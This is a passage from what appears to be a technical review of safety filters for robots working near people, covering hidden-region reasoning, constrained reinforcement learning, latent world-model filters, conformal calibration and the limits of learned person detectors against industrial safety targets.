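Earlier observations can make the worst case less severe. If a scan has just shown that an alcove is empty, and the only way in leads past the robot, nobody can be there. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies this reasoning to road traffic, discarding any hidden position that a vehicle could not have reached without coming into view.

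The stockroom's heap of plastic sheeting is also a hidden region, with the surface of the sheeting as its visible edge, so the filter would keep the robot arm away from it permanently, even after someone had added the heap to the map. But every carton and closed cupboard hides its contents too, so the designer has to exempt hidden spaces that are too small for a person. That exemption can miss a worker reaching through from the back of a shelf, who needs only a few centimetres of space.

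### Filters that check only the shapes around the robot

Some recent filters neither identify people nor assume that anyone is hidden. They keep the robot away from anything solid that the sensors register.

#### A humanoid among unfamiliar obstacles

In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) added such a filter to a learned policy that converts laser and depth readings into a walking velocity for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The filter divides the floor into 5 cm squares, marks those with something above them as occupied, and widens the occupied area by the robot's radius. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain the control barrier function h, a smooth function that is zero at the edge of the occupied area and positive in free space.

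The researchers ran ten trials with and ten without the filter in each of three settings.

| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Mean time without / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid shapes like those in training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 / 6.7 s |
| Ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 / 11.0 s |
| Thin tubes hanging at head height | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 / 6.9 s |

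The robot reached its goal in every trial. The filter needed no training on ladders or tubes because it used only their shape and position. The robot had no collisions in 20 trials among the unfamiliar obstacles, but at 95% confidence its true collision rate could still be as high as 14%.

The inequality in this filter includes the robot's velocity but not the obstacle's, so the filter would treat a person walking towards the robot as stationary until the next scan. The tests included no moving people. The laser also has trouble with glass, so Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard for one run. Because the filter works on a flat map, it might block routes that the robot could safely take.

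#### X-Safe

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for robot arms that doesn't require engineers to write a new safety function for each model. In a simulated copy of the scene, the software tries about a thousand arm poses close to the current one and checks which ones collide with something. It cuts the colliding poses out of the region around the current pose until the remaining region passes a statistical test. If the policy's action would leave this region, the filter shortens the action without changing its direction.

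With the chosen settings, the method guarantees at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of an accepted region consists of colliding poses. If no region passes the test in time, the arm moves towards the centre of the best region found so far instead of stopping.

In simulation, a Franka Panda arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 73% of attempts but was in collision for 31% of time steps. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 66% and was in collision for 0.04% or less. With RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachable sets, the figures were 53% and 0.8%. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced X-Safe's fallback with a simple stop, the success rate fell to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

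In another test, a real arm had an unfamiliar obstacle in its path. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs and succeeded in 52% of them. With the filter, it hit nothing and succeeded in 44%, but successful runs took 97 s instead of 54 s. Most failures with the filter came from a loop in which the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept pushing it away.

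X-Safe needs every object's position and size, and its guarantee covers only scenes that stay still while the arm moves. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people to future work.

### The robot that cannot move

If a robot has to allow for everything each person could do, it may find no safe action. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes it as the point at which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe".

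The blind-corner formula shows roughly when this happens. If people stand at random at a density of 0.55 per square metre, the nearest is on average 0.67 m from the robot, centre to centre. Subtracting the robot's 0.25 m radius and the person's 0.2 m radius leaves a gap of 0.22 m, at which the robot may move at about 0.1 m/s. At 0.2 people per square metre, the gap is 0.67 m and the speed limit is 0.7 m/s.

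*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites experiments with a similar pattern. In one, performance worsened threefold at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. In another, a robot stopped completely only at 0.55. The paper argues that freezing is the extreme form of a mismatch between the robot's pace and that of the people around it.

Many researchers reply that people make way for each other and will do so for a robot. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* proposes a model that predicts this cooperation. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect predictions of each person's path would not stop a robot from freezing if it ignored how people respond to it. This account of how crowds move is convincing, but a safety filter cannot rely on cooperation, because its worst-case assumption exists to protect people who may not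 step aside, such as somebody looking at their phone.

However, a policy can assume that people will cooperate while the filter guards against the possibility that they won't. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars on roads with stretches the car can't see. The planner slows the car early, so the filter seldom has to brake hard, and the car can still stop if something appears. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where pedestrians are likely to box it in. It aims to reduce freezing, but not eliminate it, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

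Others argue that worst-case filters need not make robots slow. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot can reach waypoints and cross intersections under stated conditions. For cars, *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) reports that a planner that allowed for hidden vehicles avoided every collision at three intersections while keeping a reasonable speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a filter in simulated crowds whose members made no attempt to avoid the robot. The filter succeeded more often than the planners it was compared with and had similar path lengths and travel times. But it received the state of every pedestrian within 3.3 m, which a robot that detects people poorly would not have.

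The Munich filter allows gentle contact, so a robot arm can creep forward where it would otherwise stop. This helps less with a wheeled robot, which can crush a foot at any speed.

In a stockroom, shelves will slow the robot more often than workers do. Four workers in 200 m² amount to 0.02 people per square metre, and the nearest is on average about 3.5 m away. But the filter has to assume that someone could step out from behind a shelf. If an aisle has openings every metre or so, each half a metre to the side of the robot's path, the robot has to stay near 0.5 m/s for most of the aisle. A ceiling camera that covers the openings, or shelf ends made of wire mesh, might save more time than a better filter.

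## Teaching a policy or filter what is dangerous

The filters in the previous section calculate danger from positions and speeds. Engineers can also teach a robot to recognize danger by marking the moments in simulations or recordings when harm occurred. This suits hazards that are hard to write a formula for, such as spilling an open bag of sweets. But the robot can learn only the dangers that somebody marked and that its sensors can detect.

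### A limit on the average

In the handover experiment by Mulkana and colleagues, hard contacts lost points from the same score that rewarded success, so the designers had to put a price on force. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm in a separate account. Each time step has a reward and also a cost, for example 1 while the robot is touching somebody and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

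maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward per run, J_C is the average total cost per run, and d is a budget that the designer sets. Many algorithms convert this back into a single score, J_R − λ(J_C − d). They raise λ while the average cost is over budget and lower it when the cost is under. The designer no longer has to guess the price of a contact, but still has to choose how many contacts are acceptable.

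A policy can meet such a budget on average and still far exceed it in some runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. Even a guarantee that holds "with high probability" may cover only the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy tried during learning keeps its average cost within budget, but any single run may still exceed it.

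Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy 100 times and found that the average cost of its ten worst runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they were not even "safe on average". The exception had an average cost of 19 over all its runs and 139 over its ten worst, and it earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best policies on the same task.

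Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, some of which directly targeted the worst runs. On the navigation tasks, the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within budget. Constraints on the worst runs did work for simulated running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether a policy can reliably be safe and productive in the same run. In the navigation tasks, the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, as the heap of sheeting does in the stockroom.

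Averaging over only the worst tenth of runs is also too coarse for rare injuries. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 injures somebody and is assigned a cost of 1, while the rest are assigned 0. The average cost is then 0.001, and the worst 100 runs average only 0.01 because 99 of them have zero cost. *SteinGate* (2026) proposes transforming each run's total cost before averaging so that training can target particular parts of the cost distribution, but the result is still an average over runs.

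A limit on average harm averages over people as well as runs. Suppose a stockroom with 20 workers has a limit of two hard contacts a year, or 0.1 per worker. The policy meets the limit even if both contacts happen to the one worker who clears packaging off the floor. Separate limits for different jobs would help, but someone would have to identify the packaging job before the accident. The unit of measurement also matters. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks count time steps, so one contact lasting 25 steps counts as much as 25 one-step touches.

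#### A humanoid with a budget of zero

A budget of zero would close these loopholes. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets such a budget for a Unitree G1 robot. The learned policy converts laser readings and the robot's recent movements directly into motor commands, with no safety filter to correct them.

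During training, the robot incurred a cost whenever it came within 0.8 m of any obstacle. Wang and colleagues also turned a control barrier function into a cost that penalised approaching an obstacle too fast. Both costs treat a person and a pillar alike, so the policy does not have to recognise people to learn from them.

People have a separate role only in the comfort reward, which is highest when the robot is 1.2 m from a person and falls if the robot moves closer or farther away. The robot therefore gets more reward near a person than across the room, even though it should leave people alone. Because comfort is a reward and not a constraint, the robot can also learn to sacrifice comfort to follow the commanded speed.

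In ten test runs among stationary obstacles, the robot spent 0.8 s within 0.6 m of one, while a policy trained with ordinary penalties spent 1.7 s there. The constraint evidently helped, but the robot still exceeded its budget of zero, even though the test used a shorter distance than training did. The training algorithm enforces the budget through a penalty of finite weight, so a policy can still score higher by exceeding it. Among moving humanoids in simulation, the new policy succeeded in 86% of 30 trials, against 56% for the policy trained with ordinary penalties. Wang and colleagues report that the new policy, running on the real robot, avoided a person who suddenly approached from behind, but they give no success rate.

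### What a simulator's labels can teach

A simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can label every collision with a person, even a person hidden under sheeting. During training, Wang and colleagues gave such privileged information to the critics, the networks that estimate future reward and cost. The critics received the true distance and velocity of the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions and the contact forces on the robot's body. The policy received only what the real robot would sense.

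Privileged labels can make learning faster and can teach a policy to use faint clues, such as a bulge in the sheeting. But if occupied and empty heaps produce the same observations, the policy will act the same way at both, whatever labels it was trained with. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) concludes that the policy must then either learn a robust response or be given more sensors.

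Engineers often train a teacher policy with privileged information, such as the true state, and then train a student policy to copy it from sensor readings. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when this works in *To Distill or Decide?*. Suppose the teacher crosses empty heaps at 1 m/s and stops at occupied ones, and 1 heap in 1,000 is occupied. The student receives the same image each time, with 999 examples of 1 m/s and one of 0 m/s. If it learns by minimising the squared error, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, it learns to cross every heap at the average speed, 0.999 m/s.

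Their theory measures the teacher's advantage by how uncertain the true state remains given everything the student has observed. They define the decodability error as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over the situations the student meets. For the heaps, this error is 0.001. Their bound implies that, for this one decision, a student with accurate odds can lose at most 0.002 of average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is small only because few heaps hide workers, and a student that follows those odds still crosses 99.9% of the occupied heaps.

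Copying also never teaches the student to look for hidden people if the teacher always receives the worker's position, because that teacher doesn't need to look behind a shelf. The designer can avoid this by withholding the position from the teacher too, but the teacher then has to solve the harder problem of acting without it.

### Latent safety filters

A learned filter can sit beside the policy and override it, like the filters in the previous section, but with learned predictions in place of reachable sets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one that works from camera images. At each time step it does the following:

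1. An encoder compresses the observation into a latent state z.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state, z′, that would follow from the policy's proposed action. The encoder and this network together form a world model.
3. A danger classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, gives a negative number to latent states in which a failure has occurred and a positive number to the rest.
4. A safety value V estimates the worst classifier score the robot will reach even if it does its best from now on.
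5. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over, which the software trained to keep V as high as possible.

The classifier in step 3 recognises a failure only once it has happened. Step 4 gives the robot time to react, using the rule

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

If the classifier gives the present state 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, the present value is −0.3. One future failure is enough to make the value negative, no matter how many moments are safe. The software learns V by trying out actions inside the world model, so it needs no further real accidents.

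In one simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an example run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the policy alone knocked a block over in 36%, and adding the filter reduced this to 20%. A filter based on constrained reinforcement learning, which estimates the chance of a failure, reduced it to 28%. A stricter threshold lowered that to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

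The filter can also keep a policy from completing its task by switching abruptly between the policy and the fallback. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces the switch with a small correction to the proposed action. On a real robot arm, this raised the share of tasks completed safely from 38% to 80%. The method assumes that an observation reveals whether a failure has occurred.

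Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy caution that even a perfect solution for their filter would mean only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". They trained their world model for a bag of sweets on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which somebody spilled the sweets on purpose. Engineers can't record an arm striking a hidden worker 150 times, so they would have to use dummies or a simulator, and the filter would learn how those, rather than real people, appear to the sensors.

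#### Planning for worse outcomes

When the world model predicts several possible next states, the rule above averages over them. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead make the filter plan for the worst plausible one. In their example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the camera does not show how much oil is on the spatula. The software searches outcomes close to the world model's prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, excluding outcomes unlike the training data. On a real Franka arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

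This would help with hidden people if the world model had learned that a heap may contain someone. But if the plausible set covers, say, 95% of recorded outcomes, it can leave out an outcome that occurred once in a thousand times. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) makes the filter more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been wrong. But at the heap, the first wrong prediction may come when the arm hits the hidden worker.

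### Failures the camera does not reveal

Kim and colleagues' experiments with rice and wax showed that sensors limit what training can achieve. They distinguish two ways in which a latent safety filter can lack information. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is violating the safety rule now. In a prediction gap, it can tell from its observations that a violation has happened, but cannot use them to predict the violation beforehand.

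#### Wax on a hotplate

The wax experiment, in which the arm had to lift a pan before the wax overheated, had an estimation gap. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 lifts to train the world models and used an infrared camera to label any wax above 72 °C as overheated. The arm failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials when its filter received only colour images, but lifted it every time when the filter also received infrared images.

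The colour-only filter usually failed because of its fallback, not because it missed the danger. On average it took over from the policy while the wax was still below the limit, but its fallback then left the pan on the hotplate because the filter had not learned that lifting the pan would cool the wax.

A simulation suggests how such a fallback can fail. A vehicle is allowed to drive onto a hot area but must leave before it overheats, and the colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area, where the marks never appeared. A similar filter in the stockroom might keep the arm pressed on the sheeting if the training images showed an injured worker only after the arm had moved away.

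#### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice experiment, the camera clearly showed rice on the table, but it did not show whether the bottle was full before the arm tilted it. Kim and colleagues recorded 650 pouring and tilting motions, half of them with an empty bottle. The filter used the world model to predict the next 16 time steps and intervened if the estimated chance of a spill passed a threshold. With only colour images, the world model estimated that chance at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, but with a touch sensor it did so for only one such movement.

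#### Measuring the gaps

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues calculate

I(Y; X)/H(Y)

where X is the observation, Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the robot observes anything. I(Y; X) is the mutual information between observation and label. The ratio is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles it. They estimate it by training a simple classifier on the encoded observations, so the result is a lower bound. A better classifier might extract more.

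The scores given earlier for the wax, 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared ones, are values of this ratio. The ratio is more informative than accuracy, since a classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time, which sounds adequate even though its ratio was low. Accuracy is even less informative about hidden workers, because a classifier that calls every heap empty is right 99.9% of the time.

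There can be a prediction gap even when the ratio is high. Colour images scored 0.96 for the rice because a spill is obvious once it has happened, so Kim and colleagues also tested whether the world model could predict the label 16 steps ahead. The versions with and without touch scored almost the same over all test cases, but when they disagreed, the version with touch was right about three times in four.

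#### Two remedies

For the wax, the training described earlier solved this by teaching a network that received only colour images to reconstruct the infrared ones. The filter then lifted the pan every time, but often too early. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a wide spread. The filter with infrared images intervened at 0.70.

The remedy for the rice was the stricter threshold described earlier, which made the colour-only filter stop about twice as many harmless pours as the filter with touch.

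These experiments concern cooking hazards with nobody nearby. The heap of sheeting resembles the opaque bottle because the camera does not show what is inside. If the arm's sensors register hitting a worker, the robot has a prediction gap. If they cannot distinguish pressing on a worker from pressing on a box, it also has an estimation gap. Both measures could therefore be useful for hidden people, given recordings of occupied and empty heaps.

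The remedies carry over to the robot less well. Lifting the pan is safe at any temperature and has little downside, whereas the robot would have to avoid every heap to be equally safe. The bottle was also full in half the recordings, far more often than a heap hides a worker.

### Conformal calibration

The method that set the rice threshold, conformal calibration, limits how often a learned filter accepts a dangerous action. It works with any filter that gives each action a danger score:

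1. The engineer records n dangerous actions that played no part in training.
2. The filter scores them, and the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted miss rate δ, the engineer takes the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.
4. The robot refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold.

If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. The chance that it falls below the k-th score is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. Even a poor filter meets this limit on misses, by refusing more of the safe actions.

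Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills and permitted a miss rate of 12%, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. The colour-only filter therefore refused any movement with a predicted spill chance of 2% or more. With touch, the threshold was 24%. Each filter then let 14% of full bottles spill, close to the 12% target.

#### Too few encounters

The threshold exists only if k is at least 1, which requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded dangerous cases. The table applies this to a robot that meets one heap an hour, where 1 in 1,000 heaps hides a worker.

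| Permitted share of missed workers | Occupied heaps needed | Time to meet that many |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8 | 11 months |
| 2% | 49 | 5.6 years |
| 1% | 99 | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 999 | 114 years |

No employer could justify collecting the data this way. Employers could stage the cases instead, but a volunteer lying still under clean sheeting with the arm switched off may look quite different from a worker reaching for a dropped part. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of predicting safety from images, used simulated vehicles partly because large datasets of real safety violations are rare.

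Engineers can instead calibrate on ordinary runs, which are plentiful. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses normal runs of a two-armed robot to set the threshold above which a run is unusual enough to trigger an alarm. This guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, so a system with this guarantee could miss every hidden worker.

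#### Cases that stop resembling the recordings

The guarantee assumes that the recorded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that changes in the surroundings or in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors undermine this assumption. In a stockroom, a new brand of sheeting might be enough to break it.

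The filter can also change which situations the robot encounters. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that a robot may switch between policy and fallback differently in deployment than in calibration. A robot that brakes earlier after calibration will reach different positions from those in the recordings.

People also respond to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. Data about how people cross in front of a slow car may not apply once the car accelerates. The calibration also affects how people cross, because it determines how much room the car leaves and therefore how it drives.

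Their solution starts with a margin large enough for any permitted way of driving, such as 2 m around the pedestrian's predicted path. The engineers run the car, measure how far pedestrians stray from the prediction, and recalibrate the margin. Before changing how the car drives, they add an allowance for how much the change could alter people's movements. The guarantee then holds after each update if there is a valid bound on how strongly people react. I doubt anyone has such a bound for workers who have grown used to a robot.

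### The price in refused actions

Conformal calibration sets the miss rate but does not determine how many safe actions the filter will refuse. In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They divide the latent states and actions into cells of similar situations and similar actions. Their measure, called the overlap, is the share of recorded safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

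Suppose 1,000 safe and 50 dangerous actions fall into three cells.

| Cell | Safe actions | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 49 |

Cells B and C contain 400 of the 1,000 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter making one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded dangerous action. It must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action, along with all the safe actions there. It can accept every other cell, so the minimum is exactly the overlap. If the designer tolerates a miss rate of 2%, which lets through one dangerous action in 50, the filter can accept cell B and refuse only 10% of safe actions.

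#### Three ways to use the labels

Mootz and colleagues built a filter on each of the three encoders described earlier, for the same simulated ball and block. They calibrated all three filters to miss 2% of dangerous pushes and had the same planner steer the ball to a goal.

| Design | Overlap | Safe pushes refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
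| World model also trained on labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The ranking makes sense because predicting the ball's movement and detecting danger require different information.

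The overlap explains only part of the difference in refusals. Mootz and colleagues also gave the same kind of classifier the exact positions of the ball and block, and it still refused 26% of safe pushes, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Refusals evidently also depend on how well a classifier learns from its input. The overlap varies with the size of the latent cells. Doubling the number of cells lowered it to about 85% for the unchanged world model and 37% for the separate encoder, so overlap can be used to rank designs only at the same resolution.

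The block-collision column is the most worrying for the safety of hidden people. All three filters met the 2% target over all dangerous pushes, yet the first accepted 15% of the pushes that would have hit the block. Most dangerous pushes would presumably have hit a wall, which the filter could predict from the ball's position without detecting the block. A stockroom filter calibrated on shelves, pallets and people together could likewise meet its target while missing many of the people. Calibrating on people separately would prevent this, but the recordings would have to include enough people.

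The overlap depends on the same recordings. If they include even one occupied heap that looks like all the others, every safe crossing of a similar-looking heap counts towards the overlap, and a filter allowed no misses must block all of those crossings. If they include no such heap, the crossings add nothing to the overlap and the filter need not block any of them.

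## Using a learned person detector as a safety device

Many of the drawbacks described so far arise because robots cannot distinguish a person from a cart, a carton or a heap of packaging. A reliable person detector would let a robot keep working while carts pass and slow down only for people. Developers already train neural networks to find people in photographs, and these networks are accurate enough to count visitors in a shop. Using them for safety is much harder, because the robot may injure anyone the detector misses.

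### What recognising people would gain

In the earlier example, 60 carts an hour stopped the arm for a tenth of its working time. Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021), in *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, built a workplace that avoids such stops. A depth camera measures the distance to anything that enters the zones around the robot, and software checks whether the object looks like a person. Each supply trolley carries a radio tag, which a locating system tracks to within tens of centimetres. The robot ignores trolleys that have an exemption, which a person can never have, and slows or stops for everything else.

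This system is safer than the thermal-camera method of Himmelsbach and colleagues, which treated anything that did not appear warm as a machine. If the software fails to recognise a worker on foot, the robot still slows down because the worker has no tag. The system is weaker when a worker leans over an exempt trolley or rides on it, because the tag's position is too coarse to separate the worker from the trolley. The worker's safety then depends on the camera software.

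A robot that recognises people can also respond to them differently from objects. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a robot maker argues that a humanoid meeting somebody in an aisle must first recognise "a human, not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself, which it would not need to do for a pillar. Locating body parts would help further, because the contact limits let the stockroom arm move at 0.58 m/s near a chest that is free to recoil but at only 0.13 m/s near a face.

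The danger of failing to detect a worker depends on what the designer lets the detector do. If a laser scanner still triggers stops and the detector can only slow the robot further, a missed worker is as safe as with the scanner alone, but the detector saves no time. To save time, it has to cancel stops that the scanner would have triggered, so a miss removes the worker's protection. The detector therefore needs to be most reliable when it is used to raise productivity.

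### Four networks compared with a laser scanner

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured the gain and the errors. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs at the same block. A depth camera sent images to one of four networks, which located either the worker's whole body or its parts.

The arm could move at up to 1.6 m/s while the worker was far enough away. When the worker came closer, it slowed to a speed at which a collision would stay within the limits for clamping. Bricher and Müller found these speeds by driving the arm into a force-measuring device. The speeds were 50 mm/s for the skull and lower legs, 100 mm/s for the hands, arms and chest, and 200 mm/s for the thighs.

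In the table, the delay is the longest time the system took to detect a person and slow the arm. The next column gives the distance a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers in that time. The position error combines the researchers' error estimates for the three directions into one length.

| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked | Position error | Mean cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.93 m | 24.8 s |
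| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.64 m | 25.6 s |
| Position of each joint | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.25 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.19 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
| Constant low speed, no sensor | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

The best network shortened the cycle by about 15% compared with the scanner. The two networks that located body parts saved two to three times as much time as the two that located only the whole body. Bricher and Müller attribute the networks' advantage to the scanner's large intrusion distance, C in the separation formula. If so, some of the gain comes from sensing in three dimensions rather than from recognising people. A depth camera that treated every object as a person might provide that part of the gain without the risk of misclassifying anyone, but they did not test one.

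Their separation distances look too short for a real installation. They allow only 5 mm for the robot's own movement, the distance it travels in the 3 ms needed to read its joint positions. But an arm already moving towards the worker keeps moving until it has slowed down. With the slowest network, that could add as much as 1.3 m, although the arm's reach of about 1 m limits it.

The error estimates are also lenient, because they add only one standard deviation to the average error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one reading in six would exceed such a bound. The researchers compared the networks' output with reflective markers on a volunteer's body, but they first placed the markers where the networks predicted the body parts to be, so any constant error in those predictions would have been hard to find. They measured delays for five minutes per network, which may be too short to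 catch a rare long delay.

The networks had most trouble with partly hidden bodies and with the outstretched arms of a seated person far from the camera. In some poses, body recognition found nobody. Even when a network did find someone 6 m away, the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. Bricher and Müller tested one volunteer doing one task, with ten repetitions per method. They describe their work as a feasibility study and say the system should not be deployed as it is.

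### One miss in ten million

Performance level d, the usual requirement for a protective stop, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a robot encounters a person ten times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. The robot would have ten million encounters in a million hours, so the detector must miss fewer than one in ten million.

Engineers would need a very long test to demonstrate this. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, the test must be long enough that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

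T = ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3,000,000 hours

Three million hours is about 340 years of continuous operation, with 30 million encounters. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would take 1,000 days to complete it. If the detector misses one person in that time, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network arguably restarts the count, because the new version may miss different people.

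Conformal calibration would need about ten million recorded encounters with people to permit the same miss rate.

Most people whom a robot fails to detect will walk past unharmed. If only 1 miss in 100 would lead to an injury, counting only those misses as dangerous would relax the limit to one miss in 100,000 encounters. But part of that relaxation depends on people getting out of the way, which ISO 13849-1 already takes into account in the required performance level. Counting it again would make the robot look safer than it is. Workers may also step aside less often once they trust the robot to stop.

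#### Why more frames do not solve it

A camera takes many pictures during one encounter, which would make the target easy to reach if the detector's errors were independent. Suppose the detector misses the person in 10% of frames and receives ten frames before the robot must react. With independent errors, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a thousand times lower than necessary.

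Failures in successive frames are correlated, because the frames show the same person in the same coat, posture and light. If the detector misses a worker in dark overalls kneeling in front of a dark shelf in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Suppose the detector fails in 10% of frames for most people, but in 1 encounter in 1,000 it fails in every frame. The average failure rate per frame rises only from 10% to 10.1%, but the detector now misses one encounter in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

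A second camera running the same network helps when a shelf hides a worker from the first, but if the first camera misses a worker because of their overalls, the second will tend to miss them too. Adding a laser scanner or radar is more promising because it shares fewer causes of error with a camera. Even then, engineers have to measure how often both sensors fail together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

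Hours of testing with the same people are not independent. Thirty million encounters with the same 20 workers provide little evidence of how well the detector works on anyone else. To be 95% confident that it persistently misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 different people and find none whom it persistently misses.

#### People whom detectors miss more often

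Much of the evidence on unequal detection comes from research on cars. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children take up fewer pixels, which probably explains some of the difference.

In a 2025 test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, two of three car models hit a dummy in the dark in more than 80% of runs. Reflective strips on the dummy's clothing appeared to make detection worse. These percentages do not apply to robots, whose detectors differ from car systems, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may have trouble detecting people in the high-visibility vests common in warehouses.

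Figures for wheelchair users are much scarcer. A wheelchair changes a person's outline and hides part of the legs, and wheelchair users probably make up a small share of most training images. Bricher and Müller's difficulties with seated postures also suggest that wheelchair users may be harder to detect, although their volunteer was not in a wheelchair.

An average can hide such a problem. Suppose that across all the sites where a robot works, 1 encounter in 10,000 is with a wheelchair user, and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of these but never misses anyone else. The overall miss rate is then one in ten million, exactly at the limit. But a wheelchair user who meets the robot ten times a day will go undetected about once every 100 working days. Separate limits for different groups would reveal this, but each group would need its own long test.

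### Whether a miss counts as a failure

The figure of one in ten million depends on treating a missed person as a dangerous failure, and the standards do not clearly do so. Performance levels describe how often parts of a control system fail. Missing a kneeling worker is a design flaw rather than a breakdown, because the network would miss the worker again if it received the same image. Safety standards deal with design flaws mainly by prescribing how engineers specify, write and check the software, not by assigning a failure rate.

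For conventional sensors, IEC 61496 treats detection separately from faults and tests it with cylinders and other test pieces. A learned person detector has no obvious equivalent. A good one should ignore the black cylinder used to test scanners, so it would fail that test.

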